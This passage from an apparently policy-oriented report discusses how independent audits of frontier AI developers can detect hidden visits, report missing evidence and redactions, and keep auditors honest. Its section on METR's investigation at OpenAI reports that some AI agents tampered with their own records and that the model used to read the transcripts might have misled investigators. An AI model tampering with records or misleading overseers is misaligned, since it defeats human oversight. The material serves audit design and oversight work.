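The same exercise may turn up a suspicious entry that proves to be accurate. According to entry 16, Osei tested K4 remotely from 10:00 to 17:30. Suppose the login records show that the account disconnected at 12:05, which makes it look as if Osei invented more than five hours of work. The computing records then show that the test ran until 17:24, because Osei had started the program and left it to finish. The entry described a real test, but it should have made clear when Osei was present.

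A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, and accusing people at step five can do serious harm. An audit of traffic stops in Connecticut suggested that up to 81 serving police officers might have falsified data, because their entries did not match records at a central state office. The law firm Finn Dixon & Herling (2024) investigated and concluded that 74 of them had probably not done anything wrong on purpose. It confirmed that one state trooper had recorded verbal warnings as infractions to look more productive.

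The NRC also found innocent or partly innocent causes at nuclear plants. Some operators thought that signing a log meant only that somebody had inspected the area, not necessarily the person signing. At one plant, the operators couldn't reasonably have completed their rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to keep changing in and out of protective clothing. If an AI auditor's schedule requires 12 checks of live settings but pays for eight, the reconciler should look at the schedule before blaming the auditor for sparse entries.

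Reconciliation also can't prove that the auditor did any useful work during a visit. In January 1992, two technicians at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia tested part of the system that shuts down the reactor. According to the NRC, they didn't follow the procedure properly and then made up the data on the form. Because they had been working on the equipment, a comparison with door records might have found nothing wrong. Checking the work requires the test results and working papers.

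### Estimating how many visits are missing from every list

Reconciliation can find a visit that appears on at least one list, while a method called capture-recapture can estimate how many visits appear on none. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake.

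For visits, each list counts as one catch. Suppose the badge system lists 40 visits, the auditor's file lists 36, and 30 visits appear in both.

| | In the auditor's file | Not in the auditor's file |
|---|---|---|
| In the badge system | 30 | 10 |
| Not in the badge system | 6 | Unknown |

The badge system recorded 30 of the 36 visits in the auditor's file, or about 83%. If it recorded the same share of all visits, its 40 visits are 83% of the total:

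total visits = 40 × 36 / 30 = 48

The two lists contain 46 different visits between them (30 + 10 + 6), and about two more are probably missing from both. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 46 to 57 visits in total, so zero to 11 could be missing.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't affect a visit's chance of being on the other. This assumption fails if the lists share a source. If the auditor fills in the file each month from a printout of the badge data, all 36 visits in the file will also be in the badge system. The estimate is then 40 × 36 / 36 = 40, which suggests that nothing is missing, however many visits the badge system failed to record.

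Collusion has a similar effect. Suppose the auditor and the developer held ten more visits and deleted them from both lists. The figures would still be 40, 36 and 30, and the estimate would still be 48, but the true total would be about 58. Capture-recapture is therefore a good way to estimate how many visits were left out through carelessness, but it is poor at detecting visits that both parties agreed to hide.

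The lists must also cover the same kind of visit. If the six visits missing from the badge system were all video calls, they could never have appeared there. The reconciler should then compare only in-person visits, with 40 in the badge system, 30 in the file and 30 in both. The estimate is 40 × 30 / 30 = 40, so there is no sign of an in-person visit missing from both lists. The video calls need a separate comparison, perhaps between the file and the developer's calendar. Short visits cause the opposite error. Both people and systems often fail to record them, so the estimate tends to be too low.

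A third list can help check the estimate. If the auditors' travel claims include five trips that took place but appear on neither of the other lists, then at least five visits were missing and the estimate of two was too low. The calculation can't identify the missing visits or prove that anyone hid them, but it helps the reconciler decide whether to keep looking.

### Making an omission visible

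Searching old records is slow, so the audit contract should set up the log so that an unrecorded visit leaves a gap.

The simplest way to find unrecorded visits is to number the log entries. If the log jumps from 22 to 24, someone has removed an entry or failed to write one. But if auditors number their own entries after each visit, they can leave out a visit and give its number to the next visit. The custodian should therefore issue the number before the visit, and the developer's reception desk and login system should require it for access. If the custodian has issued 48 numbers and the log contains 46 visits and one cancellation, one number still needs an explanation. Auditors with permanent access could receive a number for each working day.

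To get a number, the auditor would send the custodian a notice with the date and time of the visit and the names of the participants. The auditor would then have two days after the scheduled visit to file a log entry or a cancellation. The custodian must keep the notice secret so that the visit can still be a surprise.

After the Madoff failure, the SEC Office of Inspector General recommended a similar cross-check. The leader of each examination would make sure it was in the tracking system, then initial the planning memorandum to confirm this. If the initials were absent, a reader would know that the entry might be missing. The Inspector General also wanted one person to report each month how many examinations had opened, closed or remained open. If a month began with six open examinations, and three more opened and two closed, seven should remain. A total of six would mean that someone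 had dropped an examination without closing it, as happened in 2004 when an examination team moved to other work. The totals can't reveal an examination that nobody entered, so the SEC needed both measures.

An empty month in a log could mean that nobody visited or that nobody recorded the visit. The lead auditor and a senior manager at the developer should therefore sign a statement for every period without a visit. Such a statement could read, "From March 10 to March 31, 2029, no member of the audit team entered the developer's premises, used its systems or discussed the audit with its staff."

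A single taxi receipt or login can be enough to disprove a statement that no visit took place, so people who want to hide a visit have to deal with every trace. Suppose a hidden visit left four traces that they couldn't reach, and a search has a 40% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the search will find at least one 87% of the time (1 − 0.6^4).

Before signing, the signers should ask everyone on their teams and check the login records, because a manager who signs "to the best of my knowledge" without asking anyone has promised very little. Someone will eventually forget a phone call, so the contract should allow a week for corrections. Otherwise, a person who remembers the call the next day has a reason to keep quiet about it.

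### Reports from staff

Numbering visits doesn't help if the lead auditor and the head of safety settle the findings over dinner, because the dinner wouldn't be numbered as a visit. But an assistant who booked the table may know about it, and a colleague may have heard about it the next morning.

People often stay silent even when they have a way to report problems. MSHA offered miners a free telephone line for anonymous complaints, and the operator of Upper Big Branch had its own line. Yet MSHA received no complaints about conditions underground for about four years before the explosion, despite the mine's long record of violations. Miners testified that they were reluctant to use the company's line because they feared retaliation. Once, when a foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, someone overheard the company's president threatening to get rid of the whole crew. If an AI developer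 has received no reports about its audit, that does not prove the log is complete.

The whistleblower section of the Illinois Act doesn't cover reports made only to the external auditor, who may be the person hiding the visit. The audit contract should let employees of both organisations report to the custodian in confidence and should forbid both organisations from punishing them for doing so.

Instead of waiting for volunteers, the custodian can also send everyone in the teams under audit a monthly list of their recorded meetings with the auditors and ask whether anything is missing or wrong. People with no recorded meetings should get the message too, since they may have attended one that wasn't recorded. Because everyone has to answer, a reply doesn't mark anyone as an informer.

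The custodian should treat a report as a lead and look for a trace that confirms it. At Boeing, the NTSB interviewed 17 people from the production line and took statements from others, and none of them said they knew who had opened the panel. A senior Boeing executive initially said that the workers who move aircraft had closed it, then agreed at a hearing that nobody had identified who did in the interviews.

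### When the same people control every record

The chance of finding a hidden visit depends mostly on who is hiding it.

| Who is hiding the visit | Records outside their control | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | The developer's door, login and calendar records | Good, if someone compares them with the log |
| One team at the developer | The audit log, and the security department's records | Good |
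| The developer's management | The audit log and working papers, and records held by landlords, airlines and cloud companies | Good if the auditor kept a log, otherwise fair |
| The auditor and the developer together | The custodian's notices, outside companies' records, and what employees remember | Poor, unless they used the developer's premises or systems |
| Everyone who holds a record | None | Depends on a mistake or a confession |

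An independent record can come from within the same company. At Seabrook, the security department's door system exposed an operator who worked for the same plant. A developer can get some of this protection by having people outside the audited teams keep its door and login records. This doesn't protect against senior managers who can give orders to both the record-keepers and the audited teams.

Collusion between the auditor and the developer is the hardest case an investigator can realistically solve. It doesn't require bribery, because an auditor who wants next year's contract and a developer that wants a clean report may both prefer to leave an awkward meeting unrecorded. Even AAL-4, the level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rule out deception by the developer, assumes an honest auditor.

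The first Illinois audits therefore can't guarantee a complete list of visits. They can ensure that at least one record is outside both parties' control, and the easiest way is probably to send a notice to a custodian before each visit. The two sides have to agree on this before the audit starts, because a notice sent after a visit is only another statement by the auditor.

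## Reporting what was found and what could not be checked

Most readers of an audit have only the published report, often with passages missing, and must decide from it how far to trust the conclusions. When evidence is missing, the report should make clear whether the developer kept it from the auditor or the auditor saw it but can't publish it. In the first case nobody independent has checked the point, while in the second the auditor has, but readers have to take the auditor's word for it.

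### What the report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Readers also need to know what information the auditor couldn't get, what the developer disputes and who is responsible for the findings. The table applies this to the imaginary K4 audit.

| Part | What readers need | Example from the K4 audit |
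|---|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | The models, period and claims examined, and what the auditors left out | 40 releases in 2028; models used only by staff excluded |
| Level of assurance | How much the auditors took on trust | AAL-2, so a sophisticated fraud could have escaped them |
| Access | What arrived, what arrived late and what the developer refused | Minutes of the May 29 release meeting refused |
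| Method | Tests, samples and changes to the plan | 60 hacking tasks planned, 59 counted |
| Conclusions | An answer to each question, with its uncertainty | K4 solved 17% of the tasks; the limit was 15% |
| Developer's objections | The objection and the auditors' reply | Head of safety considers two more tasks faulty; auditors disagree and explain why |
| Conflicts of interest | Ties to the developer, its rivals and its investors | Osei worked for the developer until 2025 |
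| Signature | A named person and a date | Osei, April 2, 2029 |

An audit report should give as much space to what the audit excluded as to what it covered. Otherwise, a reader who learns that 40 releases had safety reviews may assume that all the company's models did, including those that only its staff use.

The conclusions should state how uncertain a score is, as well as the score itself. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, describes estimates of uncertainty as critical to statistical validity. K4 solved 10 of 59 tasks, or about 17%. If those tasks are a random sample of the tasks an attacker might set, K4's true success rate could be from about 9% to 28%. K4 exceeded the developer's 15% limit if that limit applies to the score on this test. But the test doesn't prove that K4 would solve more than 15% of other hacking tasks, and the report should explain this distinction.

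The developer's objections belong in the report even when the auditors reject them. The Government Accountability Office routinely prints an agency's comments with its own reply. Readers can then judge the dispute themselves, and the developer has less reason to press for changes in private.

The date next to the signature is the date the auditors stopped collecting evidence. The auditors should also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report. Anyone who later obtains the full text, such as a court, could then confirm that it is the version the auditors signed.

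### AEF-1 and the international guidance

AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates version 1 to December 4, 2025, and lists Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and Charles Foster as the standard's first three authors. Evaluators helped write the rules they work under, since Stosz, according to NPR, chairs the forum and heads governance at Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

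AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation, such as how much time the evaluators have and their ties to the developer. Its main value is that it gives readers a common standard to compare disclosures against, such as the disclosure that SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model. SecureBio now applies its own principles, which expand on AEF-1, to all its model assessments.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are weaker, and that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose if a competitor owns part of their organisation, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. It is also lenient about family and friends, and doesn't require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies.

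Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. The example is a caricature, but it shows why disclosing only current jobs and shareholdings isn't enough. An auditor can fix most of this by disclosing more than AEF-1 requires, including job offers, relatives' shares and major donors' investments.

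Disclosure does less to counter the influence a developer has over auditors who hope for future access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using the prospect of another invitation to influence the current evaluation. A report can warn readers about this pressure, but only rules that take the choice of auditor away from the developer would remove it.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. It also calls for them to disclose their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms of the work. Companies would have to let evaluators report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This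 would help readers because a single agreed conclusion can hide how close the judgment was.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI institutes, issued guidance on testing in July 2026. The document, *Best Practice*, asks evaluators to decide what they are measuring, and why, before they begin, and to include this in their reports. It also asks them to define the ability being tested precisely, acknowledge what the test leaves out, and record any changes to the procedure and their effect on the results. When software grades the answers, evaluators should check a representative sample of its grades against human judgment.

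The guidance mostly covers automated tests that use existing questions to measure what models can do. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. An auditor could follow all of it when testing K4 and still have no guidance on what a score of 17% implies about the developer's claims. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* helps a little. It advises evaluators to explain which opportunities or risks they are testing for and what kind of user they have in mind, because a result for a typical customer may not apply to a skilled attacker.

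### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors have standard terms to tell readers that something is wrong or missing. The rules are in International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705), which many countries use, and in the PCAOB's AS 3105, which applies to companies listed in the United States. A clean report gives an unqualified opinion. Otherwise, the auditor decides whether the evidence shows an error or is missing, and whether the problem is confined to one part of the accounts or is "pervasive", meaning it undermines them as a whole.

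| | Serious but confined to one part | Serious and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows an error | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair except for this | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
| The evidence is missing | Qualified opinion: fair except for what the missing evidence might show | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

An auditor gives an adverse opinion when they have enough evidence to know that the accounts are wrong, and a disclaimer when they don't have enough to know either way. A disclaimer is therefore not a milder form of adverse opinion. Under ISA 705, auditors who disclaim must still describe any serious errors they found, so they can't use a disclaimer to avoid reporting bad news.

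The auditor's response also depends on why the evidence is missing. If a flood destroyed the invoices, the auditor looks for other evidence. If the managers refuse to hand them over, ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask them to reconsider, then raise the matter with the people who oversee the managers, usually the board. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should resign where this is practical and legal, and otherwise disclaim. AS 3105 is stricter in one respect, because the auditor should ordinarily disclaim when restrictions imposed by the client significantly limit the audit.

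AS 3105 also bars the auditor from writing "except for the limit on our work", because this describes the auditor's difficulties instead of the accounts. The exception has to concern what the missing evidence might have revealed.

The SEC generally won't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion, given an adverse one, or qualified it because of missing evidence, so a company gains little by withholding invoices. No equivalent rule applies to AI developers. Without one, a developer with a damaging document may prefer to withhold it and receive a disclaimer rather than an adverse opinion.

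### Applying the opinions to a withheld document

In the K4 audit, the developer's general counsel refused to hand over the minutes of the May 29, 2028 release meeting, even with the legal advice redacted. The auditors must decide how much the withheld minutes matter to each conclusion.

The auditors can establish whether a safety review took place from the review report and the original test results, so they hardly need the minutes for that. But the minutes could settle whether the people who approved the release knew those results. The auditors could write, "Except for anything the minutes of May 29 might show about what the managers knew, we found that the developer completed its review of K4 before release."

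If the general counsel had refused to provide the minutes and approval emails for all 40 releases, the gap would be pervasive. The auditors could still report that 40 review documents exist, but they should disclaim an opinion on whether the reviews influenced any of the releases.

If the developer instead hands over everything and the auditors find that 12 of the 40 releases had no review, they should give an adverse opinion. A single missing review is harder to classify. It would make the claim that every release had a review false, but the developer might still have "substantially complied" with the Illinois Act, which is what an auditor under that Act must determine. The report should state both whether the claim is true and whether the developer substantially complied.

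Under the Illinois Act, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied, but the Act doesn't mention cases where the auditor can't tell. An auditor who can't tell should say so plainly rather than write that they "found no material deviations", which would be true even if they had seen no documents.

Brundage and colleagues propose drawing adverse inferences from unjustified refusals, which goes further than financial auditing does. This makes withholding evidence less attractive, but it can be unfair to a developer with a good reason, such as protecting legal advice. Counsel's refusal to supply the minutes with that advice redacted is much harder to justify, and the auditors could reasonably treat it as a sign that the rest of the document was unhelpful to the developer.

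### Redacting the published version

The developer usually decides what to remove from an audit report before publication. Illinois law gives it that power within limits, and voluntary assessments have often given it more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which outside evaluators could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. The company also published its own summary of an evaluator's key findings.

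Redaction can mislead readers without making any sentence false. Suppose a model passed two safety tests and failed a third, and the developer removes the third result from the report for security reasons. Everything left in the report is true, but readers will think the model passed all its tests.

The auditor should number each cut in the report and state its approximate length, the kind of information removed, the reason for removing it, the conclusion the removed text supports, and whether the auditor agrees with the cut. An entry might read, "Cut 7 removes two paragraphs describing how testers got past the filter. They were removed for security and support our conclusion that the filter is inadequate. We agree with the cut." This tells readers that the filter is inadequate without revealing how to get past it. If the subject of a passage is secret, the auditor can still say whether the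 passage made the developer look better or worse.

The auditor also has to vouch for the shortened version as a whole. Under ISA 810, the financial auditing standard for this, an auditor reports whether a summary is consistent with the full accounts or is a fair summary of them. If the opinion on the full accounts was qualified, the report on the summary has to repeat and explain the qualification. If the auditor gave an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the full accounts, they can't give any opinion on the summary.

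An AI auditor could sign a similar statement that readers of the full report and the published one would reach the same conclusions, except where noted. The auditor should refuse to sign if the developer has removed the only serious failure from the published report. The contract must let the auditor publish the refusal, or the developer could leave out the statement.

### Who should receive the full text

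Developers have good reasons to withhold parts of an audit report from the public. The Canadian institute favours maximum transparency, but in summarising the institute's argument, UK AISI notes an exception for sensitive details, such as test questions on biological weapons or cyberattacks and ways to defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing these details could help attackers, or make the tests unreliable if future models trained on the answers.

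These reasons apply less to a regulator, which can keep the information confidential and has no competing product. Developers can reply that every extra copy could be stolen, and that governments get hacked too. The SEC disclosed in 2017 that intruders had broken into its system for company filings and might have traded on what they read. The case for sharing the full text also depends on what the assessment is for. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to the developer's own risk assessments. If that were their only purpose, the full text would not need to leave the company.

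A legally required audit is also meant to let the authorities enforce the law. An official who sees only the redacted copy can't tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides a violation. The risk of theft is a reason to handle the full report carefully, for example by having officials read the most sensitive pages on the developer's premises, but not a reason to withhold those pages from them.

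The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to publish their yearly audit reports within three months of receiving them. Companies may remove confidential information and details that would endanger security or harm users from the published version, but they must send the complete report to the European Commission and the national regulator, with their reasons for each removal. The first reports came out in late 2024.

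Auditors under the Digital Services Act give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, they must recommend specific measures and a timetable, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. If the auditors couldn't check something, they must explain why. Illinois has no express rule of this kind.

Under the Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion on one obligation makes the overall opinion on the company's legal obligations negative. A platform that fails one obligation out of 80 therefore gets the same overall opinion as a platform that fails 40. The number of negative opinions is a poor measure of how well companies behave, so readers need the conclusions on each obligation.

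Publication also doesn't guarantee that an audit was demanding. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, and some of the platforms' duties are vague. For example, they must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks their services create, but the Act doesn't say how much risk may remain. An auditor then has to choose a standard, and the company's own policies are the easiest one to find. Illinois auditors will have the same difficulty with vague safety frameworks.

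### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in is a useful example because the investigators published so much about their own work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

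On July 29, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about what the AI agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, although related activity had begun earlier and continued afterwards. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

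They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut off from its own researchers too. METR's account of the three visits shows how much the evidence changed.

| Visit | Evidence | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts of agents' activity, then about 200 more; the full set of messages between agents came late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
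| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with more time and computing power | More, but the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts in total | Answers based on the vast majority of the activity |

METR measured the gap by choosing messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. In the second round, it found the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six of the same 15, then ran a larger check and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. With the final set, METR traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in its data. A sample of that size can't by itself rule out a gap of about 5%, but the test is far better evidence than a developer's promise that the files are complete.

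In a financial auditor's terms, METR's first draft was close to a disclaimer, and the final report resembles a qualified opinion. On August 3, METR had offered to proceed with the incomplete data if it could describe the limits clearly, and OpenAI initially chose that option because assembling more data would take time. If the work had stopped there, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the activity.

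METR also lists what it had to take on trust. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. Some of the agents had tampered with parts of their own records, and METR couldn't rule out tampering it had missed. The AI it used to read the transcripts was one of the two models under investigation, and METR says it might not have noticed if that model had misled it. For several of its automated searches, METR says it didn't have time to read much of the output.

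OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's public report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30, so METR paraphrased others and labeled them as such. METR states on the first page that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is close to the signed statement suggested above.

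METR reports that it exchanged drafts with OpenAI several times between August 1 and August 24, and that it changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. It doesn't list those changes, so readers can't tell whether METR softened a sentence to correct an error or because of pressure from OpenAI. METR also wrote part of the first draft on OpenAI's premises and received it back from the company the next day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an assessment can lose credibility if the developer has too much control over evaluators' notes and records. Nothing suggests that OpenAI altered the draft, but a copy kept outside the company would have shown whether it did.

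Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the report objected to the small team and the narrow questions. One wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could cut the text and decide whether to invite the investigators again. The same commenter praised the investigators but criticized the terms they worked under. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. The criticism of the terms is fair, and calling the report independent is generous. But the critics could make most of their points only because METR had published the terms.

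METR's October assessment of Anthropic had the opposite weakness. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so a short statement like the one in August would have been false. Readers can examine the quotations, counts and methods in the OpenAI report and dispute METR's interpretation. With the Anthropic report, they know roughly what is missing but mostly have to rely on METR's judgment. This is a strong reason to let a second expert or a regulator read the full version.

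## Checking the auditor and acting on false records

When most of the evidence is secret, readers depend on the auditor's honesty and care, so someone has to check the auditor. This matters more because the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### Why a fixed fee doesn't make an auditor independent

Illinois will forbid audit fees that depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor paid a fixed fee still has a reason to please the developer, who will choose next year's auditor. Brundage and colleagues support the ban but think it is not enough, because letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

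The bias can be unintentional. In the imaginary K4 audit, the auditors had to decide whether three hacking tasks were faulty, and dropping all three would have turned a fail into a pass. An auditor who hoped to return next year might have found the head of safety's arguments a little more persuasive. A long audit involves dozens of such decisions, and each can look reasonable by itself.

Competition for clients can also push fees so low that auditors skip work. Even the lowest assurance level should cost at least $300,000, so if an auditor offers to examine a frontier developer for $50,000, readers should ask which tests the auditor plans to leave out.

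### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from environmental auditing in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, the safeguards were strong. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports, and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements.

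Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants. They randomly placed about half the plants under the new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
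3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more.

In the trial, auditors working under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

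The new rules reduced these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly on plants far above the limit, so an accurate report posed the greatest risk to those plants.

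Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each part. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also explain why the parts probably depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the readings might have started colluding with the auditors.

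### How far the result carries over to AI

An AI audit is harder to repeat than a pollution reading because two experts may honestly disagree about whether a safety review was thorough. But a second auditor can still rerun hacking tests, match a sample of releases to their reviews and confirm that the documents in the working papers exist.

The small number of auditors is a harder problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Suppose only six organisations can audit a frontier AI developer. If two of them employ people who recently left the company and a third works for a rival, only three are eligible. Choosing randomly among those three still stops the developer from picking the most lenient auditor. If only one is eligible, random assignment has no effect, and the audit system has to rely more on repeat checks.

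AI auditors also have few clients, so they will probably audit the same developer again. Random assignment prevents the developer from dismissing an auditor, but not from answering slowly or offering a friendlier auditor free computing power. The Gujarat regulator also had power over the plants, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial. If nobody acts on an accurate AI audit, the developer has less reason to change its behaviour.

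Random assignment and central payment would therefore probably make AI audits more honest, but there is no good reason to expect the same 80% improvement. The Illinois Act lets developers choose their auditors, but it does not appear to stop them from asking an independent body to choose, so they could try this before any law required it.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main weakness in AI audits |
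|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period between jobs | Auditors who judge former colleagues or hope for a job | Excludes many of the few experts |
| Limit on income from one client | Fear of losing an important client | There are few frontier developers, and free computing power may not count as income |
| Payment from a pool | The developer's control over the auditor's pay | The developer may still choose the auditor |
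| Named lead auditor | Nobody takes personal responsibility | A respected name can front for other people's work |
| Second auditor repeats a sample | False or careless results | Needs more money, access and experts |

A long cooling-off period could exclude too many people who understand how frontier models work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. Their proposal would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own.

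In other fields, a client usually counts as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees. AI auditors may need a higher limit, or may have to take on clients outside frontier AI. A firm can also stay under the limit while one of its offices depends heavily on a single client. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was a vital client for Andersen's Houston office, where the lead auditor worked. AI audit firms should also check how much each team depends on one developer.

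A payment pool could draw money from developers, insurers, business customers or the government. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, Anthropic's 2026 policy framework also proposed government or pooled funding. A levy of only 0.01% on a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $5 million a year, roughly the cost of continuous auditing at the higher assurance levels.

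Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when they underestimate a risk. However, Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An auditor who worked for an insurer might therefore neglect the catastrophic risks that the Illinois audits cover. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Neither the Illinois Act nor California's new laws created an alternative.

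Naming the lead auditor takes almost no effort, and Illinois will require that person's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results. A signature also makes it harder for a lead auditor who never read a subcontractor's work to blame the subcontractor for it.

Repeating a sample of the tests is the only one of the five safeguards that can directly expose a false result. Suppose an auditor reports 50 tests and has invented the results of five. A second auditor who repeats ten at random has a 69% chance of including at least one of those five. If the first auditor invented only one result, the chance is 20%. The second auditor should choose the tests after the first has filed the results, and should use a stored copy of the same model, because the developer may have updated the model since. Models also vary from run to run, so a small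 difference between the two auditors' scores doesn't prove either cheated.

### How the PCAOB inspects audit files

The PCAOB already inspects financial auditors, every year for firms that audit more than 100 listed American companies and at least once every three years for most others. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the process. Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, and the firm has no say in the choice. They read the working papers for selected parts of each audit and interview the audit team. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they send a written comment, which the firm may answer. The published report describes the most serious deficiencies without naming the audited companies.

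Inspectors should keep secret which audits they will choose, because a firm that knows can fix the files before they are inspected. In 2019, KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because its staff had used stolen information about upcoming PCAOB inspections to revise the working papers of finished audits.

A serious deficiency, in the PCAOB's sense, means the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be correct. The table shows the percentage of inspected audits with such deficiencies, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

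| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that the deficiency rate across all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports further improvement at a broad range of firms in 2025. These rates probably overstate the problem, because inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits. Internationally, however, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose from 26% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, according to a survey described in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

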